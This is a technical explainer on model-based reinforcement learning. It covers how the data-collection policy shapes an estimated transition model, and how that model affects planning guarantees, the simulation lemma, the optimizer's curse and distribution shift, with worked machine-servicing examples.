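# Planning on an estimated transition model: how the data-collection policy shapes what the plan is optimal for

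## Estimating a transition model and planning on it

Model-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making a series of decisions in an environment whose workings the agent does not know in advance. The agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, records what it does and what happens next. It uses these records to estimate a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action taken. It then plans by computing the course of action that would bring the most reward if the model were correct.

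The main reason to estimate a transition model is that learning the transitions can take less data than learning the behaviour directly. Methods that learn by trial and error without a model need a great many trials. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) mentions a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated data before it could manipulate a Rubik's cube. A learned model can also serve several goals, because the agent can plan again on the same model when the rewards change (*Model-based RL*, course slides).

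The plan is optimal for the estimated transition model. That model is estimated from data collected under one policy, and the plan usually prescribes a different one.

### The decision process

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

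Suppose a machine is either good or worn. A good machine runs, earns 10 a day, and has a 0.2 chance of being worn the next morning. The owner can either run or service a worn machine. Running it earns 4 and leaves it worn. Servicing it earns nothing that day and makes it good again with probability 0.5. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it earns on average from a given state onwards:

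$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big] \quad \text{with } s_0 = s.$$

The average is over all the sequences of states and actions that can occur. The probability of a sequence is the product, over its steps, of the policy's probability of choosing that action and the environment's probability of moving to that next state. $J(\pi, P)$ denotes the value from the starting state when transitions follow $P$. It includes $P$ because the same policy can have different values under the true and estimated transitions. For an owner who starts with a good machine, never servicing is worth 61.4, and always servicing a worn machine is worth 75.3.

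Occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares sum to 1. Some texts, including the lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence*, leave it out, so their shares sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. To get the value from the occupancy, we multiply each pair's share by its reward, add the results, and divide by $1-\gamma$. An owner who always services a worn machine spends 24.7% of discounted time on servicing. An owner who services it on one worn day in ten spends 5.5% of discounted time on servicing and about half running a worn machine, which gives a value of 64.6.

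### From records to an estimate

The agent does not know $P$. It has a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. (Rewards can need estimating too. To keep matters simple, take them as known.) If there are few states and actions, the agent can count:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{number of times } (s,a) \text{ led to } s'}{\text{number of times } (s,a) \text{ occurred}}.$$

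Suppose the second owner, who seldom services, has a pooled log from several identical machines. It records 25 days that began with a good machine, 5 of which ended with a worn one. It also records 90 days of running a worn machine, which stayed worn every time, and 10 services, of which 4 worked. The estimated chance that a service works is 0.4, while the true chance is 0.5. The error in such an estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, and servicing has the fewest observations because the owner seldom does it.

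Counting breaks down when states are numerous. A robot's camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. The agent then chooses a family of candidate models $P_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, for instance a neural network, and picks the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and in practice it means minimising

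$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a,s') \in \text{data}} \log P_\theta(s' \mid s,a).$$

If $P_\theta$ is a table with every entry free, the count ratio above minimises $L$, so counting is the simplest case of maximum likelihood. If the network predicts a numerical state as a normal distribution with fixed variance, minimising $L$ means minimising the squared prediction error. Large networks of this kind are called world models. Many compress each image into a short list of numbers and predict the next list instead of the next image.

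The data-collecting policy is already at work in this formula. As the data grow, the average loss approaches (up to a constant that does not depend on $\theta$)

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\mu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. Murphy writes the objective of model learning in this form, with $\mu$ as the share of visits that a policy makes when it acts in the real environment. In a table the weights $\mu$ hardly matter for pairs with plenty of data, because each row has its own parameters. A neural network uses the same parameters for all pairs, and there an error on a frequent pair costs more than an equal error on a rare one.

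### Planning on the estimate

Planning means searching for the policy with the highest $J(\pi, \hat P)$, taking $\hat P$ as given. There are three main ways to do this.

Value iteration suits small tables. It starts from any guess $V_0$ and repeats the update

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s')\Big].$$

Each sweep cuts the largest remaining error to at most $\gamma$ times its size, so the values converge. The best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum. On the owner's estimated model, with values starting at zero, running a worn machine has the higher value in the first three sweeps because the reward of a repaired machine is too far in the future to be counted yet. From the fourth sweep on, servicing has the higher value.

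Search at decision time chooses the next action without computing a whole policy. From the current state, the agent tries out sequences of actions on the model, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and searches again. Engineers call one version of this model predictive control. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, builds a tree of possible futures using a model it has learned. The model is trained to predict the reward, the later value and the choice of move, rather than the next screen image.

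The third way is to train a policy on rollouts, which are sequences of states that the model generates step by step. The agent learns from these sequences with ordinary trial-and-error methods, then uses the trained policy to choose actions without search. Dyna, a design from 1990, mixed such rollouts with real experience. The Dreamer agents train their policies on rollouts from a neural world model.

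Planning on an estimated model as if it were the true one has a name, certainty equivalence, which comes from economics and control theory. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, studied planners who face random disturbances over several periods. (Notes on stochastic control that are also titled *Certainty equivalence* credit Simon with the term and Theil with a similar result from 1954.) Their finding, as Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, set it out, is that under certain conditions the planner can optimise as if the future were known and then put forecasts in place of the unknown quantities. A one-period case shows why. Someone who picks $u$ to come close to a random $z$, and pays the squared miss, expects to pay

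$$\mathbb{E}[(z-u)^2] = (u-\mathbb{E}[z])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z).$$

The best choice is $u = \mathbb{E}[z]$ however large the variance is. Uncertainty makes the planner worse off without changing the decision.

The certainty equivalence theorem holds under narrow conditions, which *First Order Certainty Equivalence* (Malinvaud, 1969) gives as a quadratic payoff and linear relations between instruments and results. For other smooth problems, the paper proves only an approximate version. More importantly here, the planner of Simon and Theil knows the model and is unsure only about the shocks, as Hansen and Sargent stress, whereas in reinforcement learning the transition model itself is uncertain. Planning on an estimated model is also called certainty equivalence, but the theorem does not justify it in general.

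### Three policies

The estimation policy $\pi_b$, also called the behaviour policy in the literature, collected the data. The planned policy $\hat\pi$ results from optimising on $\hat P$. The environment-optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value under the true $P$. Computing $\pi^*$ requires knowing $P$, so $\pi^*$ serves as the standard for measuring the other two.

In the machine example, $\pi_b$ services a worn machine one day in ten, while $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ both service it every time. The estimate of 0.4 is wrong but happens to lead to the right decision. If only two of the ten services had worked, with the other entries unchanged, the best policy for the estimated model would have been never to service the machine. In the real environment, that policy has a value of 61.4, which is lower than the 64.6 of $\pi_b$, the policy that produced the log.

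People nearly always plan in order to find a policy better than $\pi_b$, so they want $\hat\pi$ to differ from it. The two also differ in structure. Every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, and value iteration returns one. But data from a deterministic policy contain nothing about the other actions in the states it visits, so a policy that is useful for estimation has to vary its actions. In practice, $\pi_b$ may be a randomised controller, an earlier version of the agent, or a group of people with different habits.

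Servicing takes up 5.5% of discounted time under $\pi_b$ and 24.7% under $\hat\pi$, so the plan relies more than four times as heavily on the entry for which the owner had only ten observations.

### Where the data come from

How much say the agent has over $\pi_b$ depends on the setting. *Certainty Equivalence* distinguishes three.

In the first, the agent has a simulator that can draw a next state from the true $P$ for any state and action the agent chooses. Theorists call this a generative model, in an older sense than the one used for image and text generators. The algorithm in *Model-based RL* uses such a simulator to draw $N$ next states for every state-action pair, then counts them. The agent doesn't need a policy to reach each state, so there is no estimation policy in the ordinary sense, and every row of the table has the same number of samples. This is rarely possible outside simulation,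 where an owner can't observe a service on a worn machine, for example, without having a worn machine to service.

The second setting is online reinforcement learning, in which the agent runs a series of policies in the real environment, and each may depend on data from the earlier ones. The estimation policy is then a mixture of all the policies run so far. Murphy recommends alternating between model learning and policy learning in this way, because a single round of estimating and planning can lead to a policy that visits states where there are no data and the model's predictions are unreliable.

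In the third setting, offline reinforcement learning, the data set is fixed before the agent starts. It may come from several policies, which may be unknown. Dreamer 4, the most recent Dreamer agent that Murphy describes, is an example. It learned its world model from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, together with their keyboard and mouse actions. Its policy first imitated the players and then improved on rollouts from the world model, with no further play in the real game. The estimation policy here is the players' behavior.

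## Optimal for the model and optimal in the environment

A policy is model-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return when transitions follow the estimated model. Planning returns such a policy $\hat\pi$:

$$J(\hat\pi,\hat P) \ge J(\pi,\hat P) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

A policy is environment-optimal if the same inequality holds with the true transition model $P$ in place of $\hat P$. The machine's owner wants an environment-optimal policy, but the planner guarantees only a model-optimal one.

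The planned policy $\hat\pi$ has a predicted return $J(\hat\pi,\hat P)$ under the estimated model $\hat P$ and an actual return $J(\hat\pi,P)$ in the environment $P$. The best policy in the environment, $\pi^*$, has return $J(\pi^*,P)$. Before acting, the agent knows only the predicted return. The prediction error is $J(\hat\pi,\hat P)-J(\hat\pi,P)$, and the loss from planning on the estimate is $J(\pi^*,P)-J(\hat\pi,P)$.

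The table gives the three numbers for three estimates of the chance that a service works. The true chance is 0.5, and the rest of the model is exactly right.

| Estimated chance that a service works | Planned policy | Predicted return | Real return | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never service | 61.4 | 61.4 | 75.3 |
| 0.4 | always service | 71.9 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| 1.0 | always service | 84.7 | 75.3 | 75.3 |

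With an estimate of 0.2, the prediction is exactly right but the owner loses 13.9. With an estimate of 1.0, the prediction is 9.4 too high but the owner loses nothing. So an owner who finds that the plan's forecast matches the takings has learned nothing about whether a better policy exists.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma gives the error that a model makes about the value of one fixed policy. Write $\hat V^\pi$ for the value function of $\pi$ in the estimated model, and let

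$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big[\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V^\pi(s').$$

This is the error in the expected value of the next state. The lemma, in the form that Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses, is

$$J(\pi,\hat P) - J(\pi,P) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\Delta(s,a)\big],$$

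where $d^\pi$ is the occupancy of $\pi$ in the true environment.

The derivation takes a few lines. The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, in the model and in the environment alike:

$$\hat V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r + \gamma \hat P \hat V^\pi\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r + \gamma P V^\pi\big].$$

Here $\hat P\hat V^\pi$ is short for the average of $\hat V^\pi$ over the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward. Adding and subtracting $\gamma P\hat V^\pi$ then gives

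$$\hat V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\underbrace{(\hat P - P)\hat V^\pi}_{\Delta(s,a)} + P\big(\hat V^\pi - V^\pi\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the left-hand side evaluated one real step later. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives a sum in which the step at time $t$ contributes $\gamma^{t+1}$ times the average of $\Delta(s_t,a_t)$. The occupancy weights time $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the sum equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\Delta$ over the occupancy.

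The table row with the estimate 0.4 serves as a check. Its policy always services a worn machine. In the model, a good machine is worth 71.875 and a worn one 56.25, so $\Delta$ is $-0.1 \times 15.625 = -1.56$ for servicing and zero elsewhere. The policy spends 24.7% of discounted time on servicing. The product $9 \times 0.247 \times (-1.56)$ is $-3.5$, which matches the gap between the unrounded values of 71.9 and 75.3.

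An error in a transition probability matters only if it shifts probability between states of different value and the policy visits the state-action pair where it occurs. The average error is over the occupancy $d^\pi$ of the policy $\pi$ under evaluation, not over the data distribution $\mu$. A model with a small average error on $\mu$ has a small average error on $d^\pi$ only if the data cover the pairs that $\pi$ visits.

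The lemma also holds exactly with the model and the environment swapped. Jamieson proves this version in matrix form in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, using the policy's occupancy in the model and its value function in the environment. This version is convenient in proofs because a fixed policy's true value function does not depend on the data.

To turn the lemma into a guarantee, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, in every state, the next-state probabilities under the policy are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total (the sum of the absolute differences). At most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability is then in the wrong place after one step, and values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the value error is at most

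$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This classical bound is loose when $\gamma$ is near 1. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it gives 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the reason. The usual proof adds a fresh error of $\varepsilon$ at every step without limit, and the total soon exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the true and modelled state distributions overlap. At least a share $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ remains. With known rewards, this leads to

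$$\big|J(\pi,\hat P)-J(\pi,P)\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the new bound is 83.2 instead of 495 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, and 33.1 instead of 49.5 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. No bound that depends only on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ can be tighter, because a small example attains this one. In the example, a state really gives a reward of 1 forever, but in the model it moves at each step with probability $\varepsilon/2$ to a state that gives no reward. Even with the new bound, an error of 0.5% per step can change the value by a third of the largest possible value.

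In the lemma, the one-step error is multiplied only by a factor proportional to the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, although practitioners often blame model-based methods for errors that compound over long rollouts. Jiang suggests that the one-step error itself is the problem. Many neural models output a single next state and are trained to minimize its squared distance from the recorded one. A small squared distance guarantees a small $\Delta$ only if nearby states have similar values. An image with a few wrong pixels can show a situation that is impossible in the real system, and the model may assign it a very inaccurate value.

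### Splitting the loss

The lemma compares one policy in two transition models. The loss compares two policies in one environment. To connect them, add and subtract the values that the estimated model assigns to $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*,P)-J(\hat\pi,P) ={}& \big[J(\pi^*,P)-J(\pi^*,\hat P)\big] \\
&+ \big[J(\pi^*,\hat P)-J(\hat\pi,\hat P)\big] \\
&+ \big[J(\hat\pi,\hat P)-J(\hat\pi,P)\big].
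\end{aligned}$$

The middle line is zero or negative because $\hat\pi$ has the highest value of all policies in the estimated model. Dropping it cannot lower the right-hand side, so the loss is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the value of $\pi^*$ plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$. Lobel and Parr use this split, as does *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015). If the model's value for every policy is within $\eta$ of the true value, the loss is at most $2\eta$.

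For the owner whose estimate is 0.2, the three lines are 14.5, −0.6 and 0. The model's value for regular servicing is 14.5 too low, and its value for never servicing is exactly right. All of the loss therefore comes from the error in the value of regular servicing, a policy the owner will not carry out.

The signs of the errors matter as well as their sizes. Errors do damage only when the model underrates $\pi^*$ or overrates $\hat\pi$. By the simulation lemma, these two errors are averages over the occupancies of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, respectively. The occupancy of $\pi_b$ affects them only through $\hat P$, because it determines which entries the agent estimated well.

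### Why the prediction for the plan is too high

A planner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, and that estimate can be high because the policy is good or because sampling error inflated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed in decision analysis that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if the estimate of each option is unbiased.

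The argument carries over to policies. Suppose that, for any policy fixed in advance, the estimated value is right on average: $\mathbb{E}[J(\pi,\hat P)] = J(\pi,P)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\pi,\hat P)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi J(\pi,\hat P)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*,\hat P)\big] = J(\pi^*,P) \ge J(\hat\pi,P).$$

On average, the predicted value of the plan $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as the true value of the best policy, and so at least as high as the value $\hat\pi$ achieves in the environment. The prediction is biased upward because the agent chooses $\hat\pi$ using the same estimates that predict its value. Estimating the value of $\hat\pi$ again from fresh data would remove this selection bias.

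Smith and Winkler simulated three options that are all worth zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment from choosing that option. With thirty such options it would be about 2.0. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the figure for options one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54, because the original simulation had an error. At that distance, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

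Unequal amounts of data make things worse, as a small example shows. An agent must choose one of 21 routes and earns 1 if it arrives. One route succeeds 80% of the time, and the estimation policy tried it 100 times. Each of the other twenty succeeds 50% of the time, and the estimation policy tried each only 4 times. A 50% route has a chance of $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$ of showing four successes in four tries. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is

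$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 0.72.$$

When that happens, the agent takes such a route, expecting a return of 1.0 and getting 0.5, although 0.8 was available. In most of the remaining cases the agent takes the good route, because the best of the other routes then has three successes in four tries. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the plan's predicted return averages about 0.95 and its actual return about 0.57.

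No estimate in this example is biased, and the good route's estimate is the most precise. The planner errs because twenty entries are noisy enough to look better than they are. If the estimation policy had tried every route 100 times, a 50% route would have matched or beaten the good one less than once in ten thousand repetitions. An agent that mostly follows a route it already prefers produces a lopsided log like this one.

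Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pull harder where there is little evidence. Whether this is enough depends on the prior. If the agent starts with all success rates equally likely, four successes in four tries give an estimate of 0.83. The good route, with 80 successes in 100 tries, gets 0.79, so the agent still chooses the wrong one. With a prior equivalent to five successes in ten earlier tries, the estimates become 0.64 and 0.77, and the agent chooses correctly. Pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of poorly known pairs, addresses the same problem without requiring a full prior.

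In *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) explain when estimates of a fixed policy's value are unbiased in problems with many steps. They consider a task with a fixed number of steps, where separate samples are kept for each combination of state, action and time step. Choosing one sample for every combination gives what they call a world, in which each combination has one certain result. A fixed policy's return in such a world is an unbiased estimate of its true value because every step uses a fresh sample. Planning on the estimated model amounts to averaging each policy's return over all the worlds that the samples can form, then choosing the policy with the highest average.

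If the agent pools samples across time steps, as in an ordinary transition table, a rollout can return to the same state-action pair and reuse the same sample. Suppose a device earns 1 a day until it breaks, and each night it breaks with probability 0.5. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is worth about 1.8. An agent that has observed a single night concludes either that the device always breaks and is worth 1, or that it never breaks and is worth 10. These equally likely estimates average 5.5, so the estimate is biased upward. In other problems the bias is downward, for instance when the agent keeps retrying a repair that only sometimes succeeds. Jiang and colleagues point out that under mild assumptions this bias shrinks much faster than the variance of the estimates as the data grow. With small samples, it can add to the optimizer's curse or hide it.

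### Wrong models that give the right plan

The owner's table included a case in which a large error did no harm, because the plan depends only on whether the estimated service probability exceeds 0.207. Above that threshold, servicing a worn machine beats running it in the model, and the resulting policy is also optimal in the environment.

What has to be right is the ranking of actions in each state. One condition that secures it uses the environment-optimal value function $V^*$. Suppose the model gets the expected value of the next state right up to one constant $c$ for all pairs:

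$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') + c.$$

Every state's optimal value in the model is then $V^*$ plus the constant $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best action in each state is unchanged. The model's individual transition probabilities can still be far from the true ones. For example, the model could send the agent to a state worth 50 with certainty, while the environment sends it to states worth 0 and 100 with equal probability.

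This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the owner's case shows. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) gives the corresponding result for controllers that plan again at every step. Both conditions tie the model to the optimal values $V^*$ of the real decision problem. The usual ways of fitting a model do not use those values, so the model that predicts best may not produce the best plan. The condition is also hard to use directly, because an agent that knew $V^*$ would have little left to plan. Methods that fit models to predict values therefore use approximations of $V^*$.

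*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in an experiment with three versions of a trained world model. Plans made with the two versions that had the lowest one-step error did worse than random actions at the longer horizon. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, so the experiment cannot show that accuracy caused the worse planning.

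### What equal sampling guarantees

Despite these weaknesses, planning on the estimate has strong guarantees when the agent can sample every state-action pair equally often. This is the simulator setting, which effectively removes "the need for exploration" (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The remaining question is how many samples $N$ per pair the agent needs to find a plan whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every state. Throughout, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, the transition model is a table with every entry free, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

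Jamieson starts with the obvious approach of making every row of the table accurate. Every policy's value in the model is then close to its value in the environment, so the split of the loss shows that the plan is near-optimal in the environment. But each row has $|S|$ entries, so $N$ must grow in proportion to $|S|$, and the total number of samples in proportion to $|S|^2|A|$.

Fewer samples are enough, because planning does not require accurate rows of $\hat P$. For the optimal value function, the mirrored simulation lemma requires only that $\sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s,a)V^*(s')$ be close to its true counterpart. That sum is the average of $N$ draws, each between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ and does not depend on the number of states. The total number of samples therefore grows only with $|S||A|$.

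The remaining difficulty is the error on $\hat\pi$. The planner chose $\hat\pi$ using the same samples that estimate its value, so the draws no longer count as independent of the function that they average. This is the statistical form of the optimizer's curse. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, deal with it by analysing altered decision processes in which one state leads only back to itself. The value function of such a process does not depend on the samples from that state, which restores the independence for the samples in question. They prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

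$$N \approx \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per pair suffice for any $\varepsilon$ up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. For $\varepsilon \le 1$, no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for any planning algorithm that solves the estimated model accurately enough.

At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives 1,000 whether there are ten states or ten million. With ten million states, a row estimated from a few thousand samples is almost entirely zeros and may be very different from the true row, but the plan is still near-optimal.

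Later work removed the limit on $\varepsilon$. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) removed it for a planner that adds small random amounts to the rewards, and for a second, more conservative variant. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) then removed it for the unmodified method. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also cover the full range of $\varepsilon$ with their argument about worlds, which needs only elementary probability. Their bound is close to the best possible when the permitted chance of failure is very small, but can be looser otherwise. They also assume less about the rewards, since only the discounted total has to stay within known limits and single rewards may be large or negative.

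The sharpest result so far is in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026), where the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant over the whole range. The lower bound applies to methods that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. Zurek and Chen gave a new proof because they found gaps in the one earlier papers relied on.

These theorems describe how the need for data grows, but their constants are far too large for choosing a sample size. For ten states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and a 5% chance of failure, Zurek and Chen's formula gives about 12 million samples per pair. The theorems do show that planning on the estimate as if it were true does not waste evenly spread data. Equal sampling prevents one pair from having only four tries while another has a hundred, but an agent that has to act to collect data has no such assurance.

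### Planning with a shorter horizon

When data are scarce, it helps to plan with a discount factor $\gamma_p$ smaller than the one used to measure the agent's return. This simple adjustment gives distant rewards less weight, which shortens the effective planning horizon.

With a correct model, a shorter planning horizon can only hurt. The owner of the machine, planning on the true probabilities, stops servicing as soon as $\gamma_p$ falls below 0.645, and loses 13.9. With an estimated model, a shorter horizon also has a benefit, which Jiang and colleagues explain as protection against overfitting. They count the policies that could be optimal for some transition model, given the rewards. If $\gamma_p=0$, there is normally just one, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The set never shrinks as $\gamma_p$ grows, and when $\gamma_p$ is near 1 it contains at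 least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. A short horizon therefore leaves the planner fewer candidate policies whose estimated values sampling errors could inflate.

For $n$ samples of every pair and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_p)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_p)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma_p}|}{\delta}},$$

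where $|\Pi_{\gamma_p}|$ is the number of candidate policies. The part before the plus sign is the price of ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when $\gamma_p=\gamma$. The rest is the price of the estimated model. It rises with $\gamma_p$ and falls as data accumulate. The best $\gamma_p$ for this bound therefore tends to lie somewhere in between and to rise with $n$.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\gamma_p=0.9$, the term for ignoring distant rewards is by itself 90 out of a possible 100. Better evidence comes from the experiments, in which Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes with 10 states and 2 actions and measured returns at $\gamma=0.99$. For each process they drew data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with ten random actions, and planned with values of $\gamma_p$ from 0 to 0.99. In the process whose curves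 they show, the loss was U-shaped in $\gamma_p$. Averaged over all processes, the best $\gamma_p$ stayed well below 0.99 at every data size and rose with the number of trajectories.

The same pattern appeared when the simulator was accurate but the search was limited. In a benchmark task about collecting rocks, tree search with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories did best at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased with the number of trajectories.

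An agent cannot compute the best $\gamma_p$ without knowing the environment. Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation. They estimated one model from two thirds of the data, planned on it, and scored the plan on a model estimated from the remaining third, then repeated this with each third held out in turn. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed $\gamma_p$ at each data size, even though value estimates from a small validation set are biased.

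*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated how fast the set of candidate policies grows with the discount factor $\gamma_p$ in random decision processes. The growth was gradual, so the agent can tune $\gamma_p$ finely. If the set had jumped from very few policies to nearly all, lowering the discount factor would have been a much cruder tool. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) adds that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent cannot observe the full state.

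## Where the collected data are thin

Without a simulator, an agent that collects data by acting gets many records of the state-action pairs its policy favours and few of the others, but the plan may depend on the pairs with few records.

### Policy-induced distribution shift

Policy-induced distribution shift is the difference between the data distribution $\mu$ and $d^{\hat\pi}$, the occupancy of the planned policy in the true environment. The shift changes how often each state-action pair comes up, and therefore where the model has to make predictions, but it does not change the true transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$.

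In the machine owner's log, 20% of the records are of running a good machine, 72% of running a worn one and 8% of servicing. Under a policy that always services a worn machine, the shares are 75.3%, 0% and 24.7%. A service works half the time under both policies.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the shift affects states as well as actions. The planned policy takes different actions in familiar states, and these actions lead to states that $\pi_b$ seldom reached. Planning makes the shift worse, because a search for the highest predicted return favors state-action pairs whose value the model overstates. The usual check, testing the model on held-out records from the same log, does not detect these problems. It measures the average error under $\mu$, which can be tiny while the average error under $d^{\hat\pi}$ is large.

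Policy-induced shift is different from a change in the environment. If age lowers the chance that a service works from 0.5 to 0.3, $P$ itself has changed and the old service records are misleading. Under policy-induced shift, every old record is still valid evidence about its state-action pair, and the only problem is that some pairs have too few records. If the recorded state is complete, one can distinguish the two cases by comparing how often each next state followed the same pair in the old and new data. Under policy-induced shift, these frequencies agree up to sampling error.

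Errors that accumulate over a rollout are a separate problem too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish them from the tendency of optimisation to favour actions with over-optimistic predictions. In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors can build up even if the policy is $\pi_b$ itself. A bound that Levine and colleagues take from work by Janner and colleagues in 2019 contains both effects:

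$$J(\pi,P) \ge J(\pi,\hat P) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's average error on the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi_b$. Both $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_\pi$ measure the share of probability that is in the wrong place. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_m=0.01$. When $\pi = \pi_b$, $\epsilon_\pi$ is zero and the bound allows an overestimate of 1.8 out of a possible 10. When $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, it allows 41.8, which is more than the possible 10 and therefore guarantees nothing. The increase comes entirely from the difference between the policies, since the model error is the same in both cases.

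Janner and colleagues recommend short rollouts that start from recorded states, which limits how much model error accumulates. But short rollouts add no data about an action that the data-collection policy $\pi_b$ never took, so even the first predicted step can be a guess.

### When the collecting policy stops mattering

All estimation policies lead to the same model in the limit if the model class contains the true transition model, the recorded state includes everything on which the next state depends, and every state-action pair keeps being sampled as the data grow. The policies then differ only in how fast they reach that model.

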